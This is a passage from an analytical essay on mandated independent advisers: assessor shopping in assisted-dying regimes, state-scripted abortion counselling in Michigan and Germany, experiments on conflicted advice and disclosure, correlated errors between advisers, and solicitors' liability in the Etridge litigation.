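Official records cannot show how common assessor shopping is. Dutch review committees examine only requests that ended in death, so they do not see patients who gave up after a refusal. Their files do record how many doctors the attending doctor consulted, and Buiting and colleagues found that it was more than one doctor in 29 percent of cases. But extra consultations can have ordinary reasons. The Regional Euthanasia Review Committees advise that a doctor may need to go back to the consultant if a lot of time has passed since the consultant's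 visit, and psychiatric cases often involve both a psychiatrist and a SCEN doctor. The committees do sometimes ask why one patient needed so many consultations.

Canada's provinces and territories must report to Health Canada, the federal health department, but Stafinski and colleagues found that they differ in how much they report about preliminary assessments. If a coordinator rejects a clinician after a telephone call, that clinician has not assessed the patient, so there may be nothing to report. A useful record would list every clinician approached about a patient, what each concluded and why the search continued.

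Reviewing cases before the death would also help. Ontario's coroner and Quebec's oversight commission review every case, but only after the death. One health network in New Brunswick, Vitalité, reviews every case beforehand, when it can still stop a mistaken approval.

### The bill for England and Wales

The Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill would have required two doctors and an expert panel to approve any assisted death, which only an adult with less than six months to live could have requested. The House of Commons rejected it by 286 votes to 270 on 11 September 2026 (Los Angeles Times, *U.K. lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying*, 2026).

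The Commons passed an almost identical bill in 2025 by 23 votes. Members of the unelected House of Lords then blocked it by proposing a huge number of amendments, according to LBC's *Assisted dying bill rejected by MPs*. Labour MP Lauren Edwards introduced the new version in June 2026, and MPs rejected it at its first full debate (Bone, 2026, *Assisted dying bill defeated in House of Commons*). Another MP could bring the proposal back next year.

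In the version that the Commons passed in 2025, the panel consisted of a senior lawyer or judge, a psychiatrist and a social worker. Unlike the Dutch committees, it would have acted before the patient's death. If the second doctor refused, the patient could have asked to see only one other doctor. This would have let patients challenge an overly strict assessor while limiting their search for a lenient one.

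Opponents thought these checks were inadequate. They argued that relatives or others might coerce vulnerable people and that the bill did too little to protect disabled people. The Royal College of Psychiatrists said there were "too many unanswered questions" about safeguarding people with mental illness. Zubir Ahmed, an MP and cancer surgeon, told the Commons that he was wrong as often as right when asked whether a patient had six months to live. A second doctor may not help much here, since both doctors would rely on the same uncertain medical knowledge.

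Supporters called the existing law cruel and pointed out that people already travel to countries such as Switzerland to die. An English panel cannot question those people about coercion.

### Can doctors detect coercion?

In all 158 Dutch files that Buiting and colleagues examined, the attending doctor reported no sign that anyone had put pressure on the patient. Among the 449 SCEN doctors who described their most difficult consultation, only 1.5 percent (about seven) said it was hard to tell whether the request was voluntary, and 0.8 percent (about four) reported pressure from relatives on the patient.

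Coercion may be that rare, or the doctors may have failed to notice it. Neither study had an independent way to check. SCEN doctors often meet the patient only once, and a patient who fears or depends on a relative may deny being under pressure.

Seeing the patient alone can help. One SCEN doctor described a man who answered well when his relatives were present but showed clear signs of dementia in private. A panel with a social worker might also have looked more closely at a patient's home life than two doctors would. It would still have depended heavily on what the patient was willing to say.

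Patients can feel pressure to request assisted dying even when no one is pressuring them. Buiting and colleagues found that doctors sometimes listed being a burden to relatives among the reasons why a patient's suffering was unbearable. One assessor may see this as part of the suffering that makes the patient eligible, while another may see it as a reason to doubt that the request is free. An extra doctor or a panel cannot settle which view is right unless the law does.

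## State-scripted counselling before an abortion

Many American states have required doctors to give women state-written information before an abortion, and legislators have often hoped that it would change the women's minds. A state that prefers childbirth can write the advice itself, whereas a bank that wants a wife's guarantee has no say in what her solicitor tells her. The doctor, who also controls access to the abortion, must give the state's advice even if she disagrees with much of it.

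### Michigan's script

Michigan had a fairly typical law until a judge suspended it in June 2024. The Michigan Court of Claims' *Opinion and Order* (2025) describes its requirements. At least 24 hours before an abortion, a doctor or a qualified assistant, such as a nurse or social worker, had to confirm the pregnancy and estimate its stage. They had to tell the patient whom to contact about complications and how to get the state's information on contraception. They also had to give her a summary of the procedure, a picture of a fetus at about the same stage, a pamphlet on prenatal care and parenting, and a notice about coercion. The doctor had to explain in person the specific risks of the procedure and of continuing the pregnancy.

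The state health department wrote these documents to the legislature's instructions. The summaries had to describe help with raising a child or arranging an adoption, and include a warning that some people experience depression, guilt or anger as a result of an abortion. Doctors could add their own explanations but could not leave out a document because they thought it was wrong or irrelevant.

### The Supreme Court's test

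In the 1980s the US Supreme Court rejected scripts of this kind, partly because they aimed to talk women out of an abortion. It changed its position in *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), a challenge to a Pennsylvania law, and held that a state may express a preference for childbirth and require doctors to give women information that supports it, provided the information is "truthful and not misleading". A state could make sure women knew of "philosophic and social arguments of great weight" for continuing a pregnancy. But it could not impose an *undue burden*, meaning a substantial obstacle to an abortion before the fetus could survive outside the womb.

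The Court upheld Pennsylvania's script and its 24-hour wait. Doctors in Pennsylvania had to offer the state's booklet, but a woman could decline it, which gave her more choice than Michigan did.

Michigan's law required the summaries to list the physical complications of both abortion and childbirth, but the emotional effects of abortion only. Even if everything listed was true, a reader could easily conclude that continuing the pregnancy carried no emotional risk. Dr Charise Loder, an obstetrician who performs abortions, told the Michigan court that she warns patients they may feel sadness, grief or guilt, but that she gives the same warning after a miscarriage.

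Other statements can't be judged on facts alone. Missouri's pamphlet included the sentence "The life of each human being begins at conception", according to KBIA's *Missouri judge strikes down nearly all state abortion regulations* (2026). Biologists can say when fertilisation produces a new organism, but people disagree about whether that organism has the moral standing of a person. In June 2026, a Missouri judge struck down the requirement to hand out the pamphlet, and the state's attorney general said she would appeal.

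In June 2022 the Supreme Court overruled *Casey* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, which ended the federal right to abortion. States can now ban abortion, and those that allow it no longer have to meet *Casey*'s test when they require counselling. Since *Dobbs*, voters in ten states, including Michigan, have written abortion rights into their state constitutions, according to Cohen's *Case Explainer* (2025). The limits on a state's script therefore now depend largely on state law.

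### Counselling in Germany

Germany also requires counselling to protect unborn life, but gives the counsellor no script. Under the Criminal Code, abortion on request is unlawful, but nobody faces punishment if a doctor performs it within 12 weeks of conception and the woman received counselling at least three days beforehand. In 1993 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the state must protect unborn life but could do so mainly through counselling, reasoning that in early pregnancy the state can protect the fetus only with the woman's cooperation.

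The law therefore gives counsellors two duties that are hard to combine. The Criminal Code requires them to encourage the woman to continue the pregnancy and to show her what life with a child could be like. Under the Pregnancy Conflict Act, they must also keep the conversation open-ended, treat the decision as her responsibility, and not lecture or patronise her. They may expect her to explain her reasons but cannot force her to.

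Afterwards the counselling centre gives her a certificate with her name and the date, which confirms that the session took place but does not approve the abortion. The centre can ask her to return for another session, but it cannot delay the certificate so long that she misses the 12-week limit. The counsellor may not be the doctor who performs the abortion, and the centre may not have a financial interest in abortions.

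A certificate that only shows a woman attended counselling can still look like permission for an abortion. Around 2000 the Pope had Germany's Catholic bishops stop their centres from issuing these certificates, because women could use them to obtain abortions. The centres continued to counsel pregnant women, but the sessions no longer met the legal requirement.

Almost every abortion in Germany takes place under this rule, so researchers have no similar group without counselling to compare when studying whether it changes decisions. In late 2024 members of the Bundestag proposed keeping the counselling but dropping the three-day wait. Parliament did not vote on the bill before the February 2025 election.

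### How accurate are the booklets?

Bain (2020), in *Mandatory pre-abortion counseling is a barrier to accessing safe abortion services*, cites an audit published in 2016 by Cynthia Daniels and colleagues, which found a third of the information in state consent materials medically inaccurate. Specialists in anatomy checked statements about the development of the embryo and fetus in booklets from 23 states, so the figure does not cover statements about medical risks. Bain adds that many counselling packages linked abortion to breast cancer or mental illness, links that research has not supported.

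In Michigan, Loder testified that the department's pictures made the fetus look larger than it was, and that studies had refuted its warning about premature births in later pregnancies. Other errors had nothing to do with discouraging abortion. The department's summary listed a three-day hospital stay for a procedure that now takes one day, and it understated the pain of another. Any fixed script can become outdated, because a doctor can update her own advice when practice changes but not the state's leaflet.

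Dr Farr Curlin, a hospice physician and ethicist who testified for the law, called the same documents "a model of even-handed scientifically accurate provision of information". He conceded that the fetal pictures were outside his medical expertise. Loder was better placed to judge the clinical details, though she performs abortions and Curlin believes elective abortion is never ethical.

### The Wisconsin ultrasound study

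*Evaluating the impact of a mandatory pre-abortion ultrasound viewing law* (Upadhyay, Kimport and colleagues, 2017) provides the best evidence on whether a state's message changes decisions. Before July 2013, women at a Milwaukee clinic could choose whether to look at their ultrasound. A new Wisconsin law then required staff to place the screen in the woman's line of sight and describe the image aloud, though she could look away. The paper compares 5,342 patient records from the year before the change and the year after. A 24-hour wait applied in both years, so a longer delay cannot explain any difference between them.

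The share of women who continued their pregnancies rose from 8.7 to 11.2 percent, or about one extra woman in 40. After adjustment for differences between the two groups, the odds of continuing were 23 percent higher, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 to 50 percent. Part of this small increase may be an artefact, because the clinic could not trace women who did not return, and the study counted them as continuing even though some may have had an abortion elsewhere. A separate analysis of the trend over time found no significant effect, but it may have been too weak to detect one this small.

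How sure a woman was before the ultrasound mattered much more. Counsellors had recorded whether each patient was firm in her decision, and the odds of continuing the pregnancy were more than six times as high among women who were unsure or had no answer on record. The odds were also about five times as high for women who had to pay the full cost themselves.

Upadhyay and colleagues also interviewed 23 women after the law took effect, 19 of whom had looked at the image. Two said it had helped them decide to continue the pregnancy, and both had already been unsure. Most of the others reported no effect on their decision.

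An earlier study of more than 15,000 visits, which Upadhyay and colleagues cite, found that 43 percent of women looked at their ultrasound image when given the choice. Of those who looked, 98.4 percent went on to have an abortion. Among the few women who were unsure, those who looked were slightly more likely to continue the pregnancy, but they may have chosen to look because they hoped to change their minds.

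Together, these studies suggest that a state's message can influence undecided women but rarely changes a firm decision. Supporters can reasonably say that undecided women are the ones who need more information, but counsellors at the Milwaukee clinic were already identifying these women and talking to them for longer.

### Delay and travel

A counselling requirement can also prevent abortions without persuading anyone, much as the mandatory sessions in Chicago deterred people from certain mortgages. Bain reports that fewer women returned for an abortion after Utah extended its waiting period to 72 hours. Sarah Roberts and colleagues (2016) surveyed about 300 Utah women and found that the two visits were eight days apart on average, because women also had to find a second appointment they could attend.

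In Michigan a patient could avoid an extra trip by reading the documents on the state's website, but she had to print a time-stamped page between 24 hours and 14 days before her appointment and bring it. Providers said at least 150 people a month missed appointments because of mistakes with this paperwork, according to Michigan Public's *Judge strikes down Michigan abortion restrictions*. Renee Chelian, who runs the three Northland clinics that challenged the law, estimated that they turned away about ten patients a month. One had arrived on the last day she could legally have an abortion in the state. For others, the delay ruled out a medication abortion, and they needed a more invasive procedure.

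Dr Monique Wubbenhurst, an obstetrician who testified for the law, said that her patients always found a way to come back, and she wanted a longer wait. But she also believed that the risk of death or injury from an abortion rises by 38 percent with each week of pregnancy. If she is right, a wait meant to inform women about this risk makes it much higher when it delays the abortion by a week.

The suspension of Michigan's law allows a rough test of the combined effect of the script and the wait. Chelian testified that five or six patients a week changed their minds at clinics that perform 7,000 to 8,000 abortions a year, or roughly one for every 26 abortions. The number stayed the same after June 2024, when the clinics stopped using the state's documents and the wait. This is one side's estimate, and it would not count anyone who changed her mind while reading the website at home. Still,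 if the script and the wait had been changing many minds at the clinics, the number should have fallen.

### The Michigan ruling

Michigan's 2022 amendment allows the state to burden the right to abortion only to protect the patient's health, by the least restrictive means, and without infringing on her decision-making. The state may not burden the right to protect a fetus that cannot yet survive outside the womb, so *Casey*'s compromise no longer applied. The attorney general agreed with the clinics that the law was unconstitutional, and a separate team from her office defended it.

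Judge Sima Patel of the Michigan Court of Claims ruled on 13 May 2025:

| Provision | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 24-hour wait | Struck down | Raised costs, delayed care and cost some patients the option of a medication abortion |
| State documents and consent form | Struck down | Steered patients towards continuing the pregnancy |
| Only doctors may perform abortions | Struck down | Reduced the number of providers |
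| Screening for coercion, and notices about it | Upheld | Let providers choose their own questions |

Patel found that the state was "putting its finger on the scale". She saw no problem with giving information about parenting or adoption to an undecided patient who asked for it. She objected to giving it to every patient, including women whose fetuses could not survive.

The attorney general asked Patel to strike down the coercion screening too (Michigan Attorney General, *AG Nessel Asks Michigan Court of Claims to Find Abortion Restrictions Discriminatory*, 2025). But some patients do face pressure. Biggs, Gould and Foster asked 954 women why they sought an abortion (*Understanding why women seek abortions in the US*, 2013). Eleven mentioned pressure from family or friends, and 29 said their partner did not want the baby. Only 37.5 percent of eligible women agreed to take part, and women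 under someone else's control may have been less likely to agree.

The law's defenders appealed in September 2025, and a cross-appeal in December challenged the screening, according to the Center for Reproductive Rights' *Eliminating Remaining Barriers to Abortion Access in Michigan*. WKAR's *Appeals court finds Michigan abortion restrictions unconstitutional under voter-approved amendment* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Michigan Court of Appeals unanimously agreed that the other three provisions were unconstitutional. The court appears to have left the screening in place, since WKAR does not list it among the provisions struck down. The state cannot enforce the other three, though they remain in the statute book until the legislature repeals them.

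### The arguments for and against a script

Supporters argue that women need more information than a clinic may choose to give them. Curlin told the court that abortion providers have biases and a vested interest in their practices, so the state should set a minimum. Wubbenhurst thought it paternalistic for a doctor to decide which facts a patient would find relevant. *Montgomery* gives this argument some support, because the obstetrician in that case kept quiet about a risk that might have changed her patient's choice. Ertelt (2026) reports in *Michigan Court Strikes Down Pro-Life Laws Under Radical Abortion Amendment* that, after the appeal ruling, the president of Right to Life of Michigan complained that patients must now "go in blind".

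Their other argument concerns the fetus. Many supporters believe that abortion kills a human being, and that a state which cannot forbid it should at least speak for that human being, who has no say in the decision. Right to Life of Michigan's *Plaintiffs Notice of Supp. Authority* (2025) objected that the amendment undermines the protection of "innocent human life". On this view, a script that never changes anyone's mind has failed, even if it leaves every woman well informed.

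Opponents see state-scripted counselling as pressure presented as medical advice. Bain argues that compulsory counselling implies abortion is the wrong choice, although most women are certain of their decision before they arrive. Bain would still offer counselling to women who want it. Michigan's governor, Gretchen Whitmer, objected to "a script drawn up by politicians", according to CBS News' *Judge grants preliminary injunction blocking Michigan's 24-hour waiting period before an abortion*. Witnesses for the clinics called it cruel to give a parenting pamphlet to a woman ending a wanted pregnancy because the fetus would die.

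The concern about clinics' financial interests is reasonable, since surgeons and pension advisers have also profited from recommending what they sell. But it is a better argument for an independent counsellor, as in Germany, than for making the same clinic hand out the state's leaflets. Patel went too far in calling information about alternatives irrelevant to a patient who has chosen abortion, because a few patients change their minds at the clinic. Offering everyone the information and letting them decline it would address most of the concern about these patients.

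### Telling advice from advocacy

Advice does not have to be neutral. Ms Thorne's solicitor called her prenuptial agreement terrible, and the FCA told pension advisers to assume that a transfer was unsuitable. But the solicitor could have recommended signing a fairer agreement, and an adviser could recommend a transfer to someone who was seriously ill. A good test of advice is whether different facts about the person could change what the adviser tells her. Michigan's parenting pamphlet fails this test because every patient received it whatever her circumstances, while the coercion screening passes because the provider's response depends on the patient's answers.

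Michigan did not require women continuing a pregnancy to read that childbirth kills 14 in 100,000, the figure Loder gave the court, and then wait 24 hours. Supporters can answer that abortion calls for more caution because only abortion ends the life of the fetus. That may justify treating the two choices differently, but it relies on the state's preference for childbirth, which makes the script advocacy even if the preference is right.

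Michigan writes a different kind of rule when it has no preference about what the patient decides. The state also produces a consent form for genetic tests, but doctors do not have to use it. If they do, the law presumes that the patient gave informed consent. Doctors can therefore skip the form when it does not suit the patient.

German counselling is harder to classify because its stated aim is advocacy, but its method leaves room for advice. Whether it works as advice depends largely on whether the counsellor responds to what the woman says. The advocacy is at least explicit in the law, whereas Michigan's website had to list any provider of free ultrasounds that asked to be included, even anti-abortion groups, without identifying them as such.

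Government advocacy can be legitimate, and few people object to campaigns against smoking. But a scripted session delivers the state's message through the patient's own doctor, and the patient will normally assume that the doctor believes it. The state could instead argue for childbirth under its own name, in a leaflet that patients are free to refuse.

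## What makes an adviser independent

An adviser can be independent of one party and still be tied to another. Michigan's doctors had to deliver the advice of a state that preferred childbirth, while working for clinics that earned money from abortions. The British Steel advisers had no connection with Tata or the pension trustees, but most of them earned nothing if the client stayed in the scheme. The second surgeon in the Owens-Illinois programme could not gain by operating, but he came from a list supplied by a health plan that wanted to pay for fewer operations.

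The table takes one main example of each requirement.

| Decision | Who chooses the adviser? | Who pays? | Does pay depend on the outcome? | Who supplies the facts? | Other ties | Can the adviser stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee of a partner's debts (England) | The wife, though often not in practice | Usually the couple | No, but future referrals may | The bank, with the husband's consent | May also act for the husband or the bank | Only by withholding the certificate, on narrow grounds |
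| Pension transfer (British Steel, 2017) | The member, sometimes through an introducer | The member | Usually | The scheme and the member | Introducers who found the clients | No |
| Prenuptial agreement (New Zealand) | Each partner | Normally each partner | No | The couple, mainly the richer partner | Few, because the lawyers must be separate | Only by refusing to certify |
| Risky mortgage (Chicago, 2006) | The borrower, among certified agencies | The lender | No | The borrower and the loan papers | Reported on the loan to the state | No |
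| Surgery (Owens-Illinois, 1983) | The patient, from a list | The health plan | No | The patient and any medical records | The plan wanted fewer operations | No |
| Assisted death (Netherlands) | Usually a network that the attending doctor calls | The patient's insurer | No | The attending doctor and the patient | Sometimes a known colleague | No, but the attending doctor must justify going ahead |
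| Abortion (Michigan, before June 2024) | The clinic | The clinic, out of its fees | Largely, since the clinic performs the abortion | The state and the clinic | Provides the procedure | Only if the required steps are incomplete |

An adviser's independence seems to depend less on who pays than on whether the adviser is paid whatever the client decides. Lenders had to pay the Chicago counsellors, who still called many of the loans unaffordable. The steelworkers paid for their own advice, and it was much worse. Two cases cannot settle the question, but they suggest that a rule about when the fee is due would protect independence better than a rule about who pays it.

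The column on facts is more troubling, because the laws cover facts much less than fees and family ties. In most of the examples, an interested party or the first professional supplies much of what the mandated adviser knows. Mrs Gill's solicitor could mislead her without a bad motive, because the solicitor had the wrong figure too.

### How a first adviser reacts to a second

An independent adviser may also change how the original adviser behaves. *Conflicted advice and second opinions* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2015) reports four online experiments that tested this with small cash rewards. The first used 244 advisers and 146 clients, all university alumni. Advisers saw a grid of 900 dots, 301 of them filled in. Clients saw only nine of the dots and earned a $5 voucher if they guessed the number of filled dots to within ten.

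The first adviser knew the correct number but earned $5 if the client guessed too high, and $10 if the guess was at least 100 too high. The second adviser did not know the number but could study the whole grid, and earned money only if the client was accurate. Clients knew how both advisers earned money.

First advisers who knew about the second adviser exaggerated by an average of 173 dots, compared with 105 for those who worked alone or did not know about a second adviser. They also admitted to caring more about their own payoff. Sah and Loewenstein think the second adviser gave them an excuse, because the client had someone else to rely on.

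Clients still did better with two advisers. About 48 percent guessed correctly, compared with 29 percent of those who had only the conflicted adviser. The later experiments varied the price and quality of the second opinion, and whether the first adviser might get repeat business.

| Experiment | Second adviser | First adviser's average exaggeration (dots) | Clients who guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
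| 2 | None | 112 | 22% |
| 2 | Optional, for $2 | 173 | 40% |
| 2 | Free and automatic | 183 | 44% |
| 3 | Knows the answer, costs 50 cents | 70 | 80% |
| 3 | Knows the answer, costs $3 | 115 | 46% |
| 3 | Saw the grid for ten seconds, costs 50 cents | 142 | 16% |
| 3 | Saw the grid for ten seconds, costs $3 | 157 | 9% |
| 4, single round | None | 46 | 23% |
| 4, single round | Free | 70 | 47% |
| 4, possible repeat business | None | 37 | 21% |
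| 4, possible repeat business | Free | 31 | 36% |

The second experiment gives an unexpected reason to make second opinions compulsory. First advisers exaggerated about as much when the second opinion was optional as when it was automatic, so clients who did not buy one got the more biased advice with nothing to correct it. Only 20 percent of these clients guessed correctly, compared with 48 percent of those who paid. A right to a second opinion could therefore leave people worse off if they never use it.

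People often do not get a second opinion. *Are consumers too trusting?* (2011) found that people recognise when one would help, but are more reluctant to seek one about their own provider than about someone else's. This was partly because they wanted to keep the relationship harmonious, even at their own expense.

The third experiment suggests that first advisers behave better when a second adviser can easily expose them. It had no group without a second adviser, so the apparent improvement over working alone comes from a comparison with the earlier experiments. But the difference between expert and poorly informed second advisers was clear. The fall in surgery under some second-opinion programmes fits this pattern, because the second surgeon knew as much as the first. A solicitor who spends a few minutes on a guarantee without the bank's figures is more like the adviser who saw the grid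 for ten seconds.

In the fourth experiment nobody knew the correct answer, which is closer to real advice. The second opinion again increased exaggeration in a single round, but not when the first adviser might get repeat business, though the difference between the two cases was only marginally significant. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, also studied advisers with reputations to protect, and suggest that compulsory disclosure of conflicts may be unnecessary if advisers compete for clients.

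Competition of this kind offers little protection to people who make a decision only once. A wife rarely guarantees a second loan, and a steelworker has one British Steel pension to transfer. An adviser has more reason to satisfy the broker or introducer who sends clients every month.

All four experiments used small sums and a task with a correct answer, and in the first three a biased adviser had to lie. Real advisers have professional standards to uphold, but also much more money at stake.

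### Disclosing a conflict of interest

Regulators often let an adviser keep a conflict of interest as long as the client knows about it. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that disclosure can make the advice worse. The experiment, which Cain describes in detail in his dissertation, involved 147 students and six jars of coins, each worth between $10.01 and $27.06. Advisers examined each jar closely and suggested its value. Clients read the suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and then made their own estimate.

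One group of advisers earned more if the client was accurate. The other two groups earned more if the client guessed too high, and clients were told this in only one of those groups. Advisers also gave private estimates, and their advice exceeded these by an average of $0.82 when they were paid for accuracy, $3.32 with an undisclosed conflict and $7.10 with a disclosed one.

Cain and colleagues propose two explanations. An adviser may exaggerate to make up for the client's expected scepticism, or may feel that it is acceptable to take advantage of a client who has received a warning.

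Disclosure made clients more sceptical, but not enough to offset the rise in the conflicted advisers' suggestions. Those suggestions rose by $4, while the gap between the suggestion and the client's estimate grew by only about $2.50. The average client error rose from $5.14 to $6.69. Clients' earnings fell from $1.59 to $1.25 a round, a difference just short of statistical significance.

The coin jars were an awkward test because people tended to underestimate their value, so inflated advice could bring a client closer to the truth. With disclosure, clients' estimates averaged $18.14, almost exactly the jars' true average of $18.16, even though individual estimates were further out.

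In 2019, Sah directly repeated the main experiment, on house prices, from Cain, Loewenstein and Moore's *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). As in the original, advisers gave more biased advice when they disclosed their conflict of interest. Sah found little or no evidence that disclosure changed clients' estimates, but when she combined the two studies, clients were financially worse off with disclosure.

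*Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019) is the main challenge to these results. Volunteers playing financial advisers tended to become more biased after disclosing a conflict of interest, while those playing medical advisers tended to become less biased. Among real financial and medical professionals, disclosure typically reduced bias. Sah argues that disclosure reminds people of whatever standard they think applies, whether that is putting the client first or looking after themselves.

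Cain and Banker (2020) reply that disclosure works best in experiments that make the adviser's lying unrealistically obvious. Doctors' biases are often unintentional, so a warning about dishonesty may not address them. Both points can be right. Sah's findings on professionals are better evidence about mandated advisers than findings on students, but a solicitor who sincerely believes that the husband's referrals do not affect his advice is not lying, so such a warning may not correct any bias.

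Disclosure can also put pressure on the client. *The Burden of Disclosure*, by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, reports six experiments in which disclosure could reduce people's trust in the advice and still make them feel obliged to follow it, because they knew that refusing would cost the adviser money. A steelworker who knew that his adviser would be paid only if he transferred might have felt the same.

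Disclosure is more useful if the client has someone else to turn to. In *Biased Advice*, Robertson (2010) added an unbiased second adviser to the coin-jar experiment. Among people who knew about the first adviser's conflict, the second adviser cut the average error from $6.49 to $2.74. With two advisers, disclosure reduced the error by $1.22, apparently because people could tell whose advice to trust.

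Robertson also found that the average error was $3.56 when the unbiased adviser spoke first and $2.74 when that adviser spoke second. This favours holding a mandatory session after the sales pitch, but while the client can still back out. Participants also judged their own accuracy poorly, and those with no adviser were the least accurate and the most confident. The familiarity of coins may explain this overconfidence, but people who don't know they need advice will not seek it.

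### Two advisers and their mistakes

A second adviser is useful only if the two do not make the same mistakes. Suppose each adviser wrongly approves 30 percent of bad deals, and a deal needs both approvals to go ahead. If their errors are independent, both approve 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 percent, of the bad deals.

Correlated errors are mistakes that two advisers tend to make on the same cases. If *p* is each adviser's error rate and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, the share of bad deals that both approve is

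*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

The second term is the extra overlap that correlation creates. With *p* at 0.3, the total is 9 percent when *ρ* is 0, 19.5 percent when it is 0.5, and 30 percent when it is 1. At a correlation of 0.5, the second adviser also approves 65 percent of the deals that the first wrongly approved, and at 1 the second adviser approves all of them.

A more accurate second adviser can be a worse check than an ordinary one. Suppose a leading specialist wrongly approves only 15 percent of bad deals, but makes errors that have a correlation of 0.5 with the first adviser's. About 12.7 percent of bad deals would get past both of them, according to the version of the formula for unequal error rates. With an ordinary second adviser who has a 30 percent error rate and independent errors, only 9 percent would get past both.

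Requiring two approvals also blocks more good deals. If each adviser wrongly refuses 10 percent of good deals, two advisers whose errors are independent will together block 19 percent. They block fewer if their errors are correlated, because they then tend to refuse the same deals.

### Asking again after a refusal

Independent advisers offer less protection if the decider can keep asking advisers until one approves. If each adviser has a 70 percent chance of refusing a bad deal, the chance that three independent advisers all refuse it is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34.3 percent. The chance that at least one approves is therefore 65.7 percent, more than twice a single adviser's 30 percent error rate.

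Assessor shopping works better when advisers are independent, because each new adviser adds another chance of a wrong approval. When two advisers each have a 30 percent chance of wrongly approving, the chance that at least one does is 51 percent if their errors are independent, 40.5 percent if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and 30 percent if they always agree. Independence therefore strengthens a rule that requires both advisers to approve, but weakens a rule that accepts one approval from any adviser.

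The next table compares several rules, using the same invented error rates and assuming that errors are independent.

| Rule | Bad requests approved | Good requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser decides | 30% | 10% |
| Two advisers must approve | 9% | 19% |
| Two must approve, but the decider may replace the second once | 15.3% | 10.9% |
| Two advisers, with a third deciding if they disagree | 21.6% | 2.8% |
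| One approval from up to three advisers | 65.7% | 0.1% |

The defeated English assisted dying bill would have allowed one replacement for the second doctor before the case reached a panel. Most Canadian jurisdictions use a third assessor if the first two disagree. With these figures, allowing one replacement approves fewer bad requests than using a single assessor, but refuses slightly more good ones. Using a third assessor leads to fewer mistakes of both kinds than using a single assessor, but still approves more bad requests than the replacement rule. The choice between these two rules therefore depends on how bad a wrongful refusal is compared with a wrongful approval. The last rule is hard to defend for any serious decision unless wrongful approvals do little harm.

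A bank that receives a solicitor's certificate cannot tell from it whether another solicitor has already refused to give one. A register of refusals would help, as would a rule requiring the next adviser to read the earlier refusal and respond to it.

### Why unrelated advisers make the same mistakes

Two advisers with no financial or personal connection can still make correlated errors. If ten solicitors had each received the wrong figure for Mrs Gill's loan, all ten would probably have told her that she could afford it. To protect her, someone needed to check the figure with the bank.

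Shared training has a similar effect. Surgeons who learned from the same teachers may overvalue the same operation, and pension advisers who bought the same template may leave out the same question. Researchers have found correlated errors between AI models too. Rules about fees and family ties don't address any of these causes. An adviser from a different profession or region may reduce shared errors more than one who merely works for a different firm.

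Seeing the first opinion makes an adviser less independent, and it is the easiest such cause to remove. People's estimates tend to move towards a number they have already seen, which psychologists call *anchoring*. Cain describes an experiment in which Northcraft and Neale changed a property's listing price and found that professional estate agents' valuations moved with it, even though the agents were supposed to judge the property on things like its size, location and condition.

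The first figure people hear may influence them even when they know it is biased. Cain and Moore gave 112 students suggested answers to questions. For the US population, the suggestion was either 422 million or 141 million, when the true figure was 281 million. Some students were told that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high or too low. The suggestions strongly influenced the students' answers, and the warnings had no significant effect.

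These experiments concern numbers, so they apply most directly to a house valuation or a pension offer. A doctor assessing a patient's competence may be better at resisting a colleague's view. But Sah and Loewenstein's second advisers never saw the first adviser's recommendation, so the study's favourable results do not show that a second opinion works as well when the second adviser has read the first one.

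### A stranger who knows nothing

Low correlation between advisers' errors is easy to achieve if nothing else matters. An adviser who approved 30 percent of deals by drawing lots would make errors unrelated to anyone else's. An ordinary adviser might approve 90 percent of good deals and 30 percent of bad ones. If both had to approve each deal, they would let through only 9 percent of bad deals, but also only 27 percent of good ones.

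A useful adviser has to know something about the person deciding. Lord Nicholls defended family solicitors partly for this reason. Sah and Loewenstein cite earlier research in which advisers gave less biased advice when they advised a single person they knew something about, probably because they felt more empathy.

However, *Are consumers too trusting?* found in health care claims data that long relationships contributed to more costly treatment that was not necessarily better. Clients' reluctance to offend a familiar adviser makes the problem harder to correct.

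An adviser can often know about a person without being loyal to the people around them. The specialists at Best Doctors worked from patients' full medical records without being part of their usual care. A solicitor who has never met the couple can learn a lot in an hour if the bank sends its figures and the wife comes alone. Using a stranger costs more than using someone who already knows the family, and the stranger may still miss what a wife would tell only a person she trusts.

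The second adviser can also benefit from the first adviser's knowledge by forming a view before reading the first adviser's conclusion. In an assisted dying assessment, the second doctor could review the medical records, see the patient, and write down a provisional view, and only then read the first doctor's opinion and call that doctor to ask about the patient's character and history. If the second doctor then changed their view, the written record would show what had changed it.

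## Whom the requirement protects when things go wrong

Even an independent adviser can give bad advice, and the decider bears the loss first. She may try to recover it from the person who misled her, but that person often has no money left. Mrs Coleman, one of the wives in *Etridge*, persuaded the Court of Appeal that her husband had used undue influence, but Auchmuty notes that this did her little good because he was bankrupt. The solicitor's certificate then largely determines whether a wife can pursue the lender or the solicitor.

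### Two pounds in damages

Mrs Etridge fought both the bank and the solicitors. Her claim against the solicitors ended in the Court of Appeal with *Etridge v Englefield* (1999). In 1988 her husband had arranged to sell the house she owned and buy a much more expensive one for £505,000. The new house was security for the bank's lending and for £395,000 owed to a pension fund. Almost half of that £395,000 was an old loan to her husband's business. Mr Ellis, a solicitor, certified that he had explained the documents to her, knowing that he had not. His firm admitted only shortly before the trial in 1998 that it had not advised her on them.

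The lenders won possession of the house, and Mrs Etridge recovered only £2 from the solicitors. This was because a client has to prove that bad advice caused her loss, and the judge was not satisfied that she would have refused to sign if Mr Ellis had advised her properly. By the time she signed, the old house had been sold and the family could stay there for only two more days. Refusing would have cost them a deposit of about £50,500 and left her and four children without a home. If she had proved her case, the judge would have valued the main part of her loss at £131,978, which was her remaining stake in the old house.

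Her barrister argued that when a solicitor gives no advice, courts should presume that the client would have followed good advice. Otherwise, he said, the worse the undue influence, the harder it would be to make a negligent solicitor pay, since a wife entirely under her husband's control would have signed anyway. The Court of Appeal replied that the client must prove causation like any other fact, and that the judge had relied on the family's practical difficulties, not on the husband's influence. Auchmuty finds this unconvincing because the family could have rented a home, and the deposit was small compared with what they lost.

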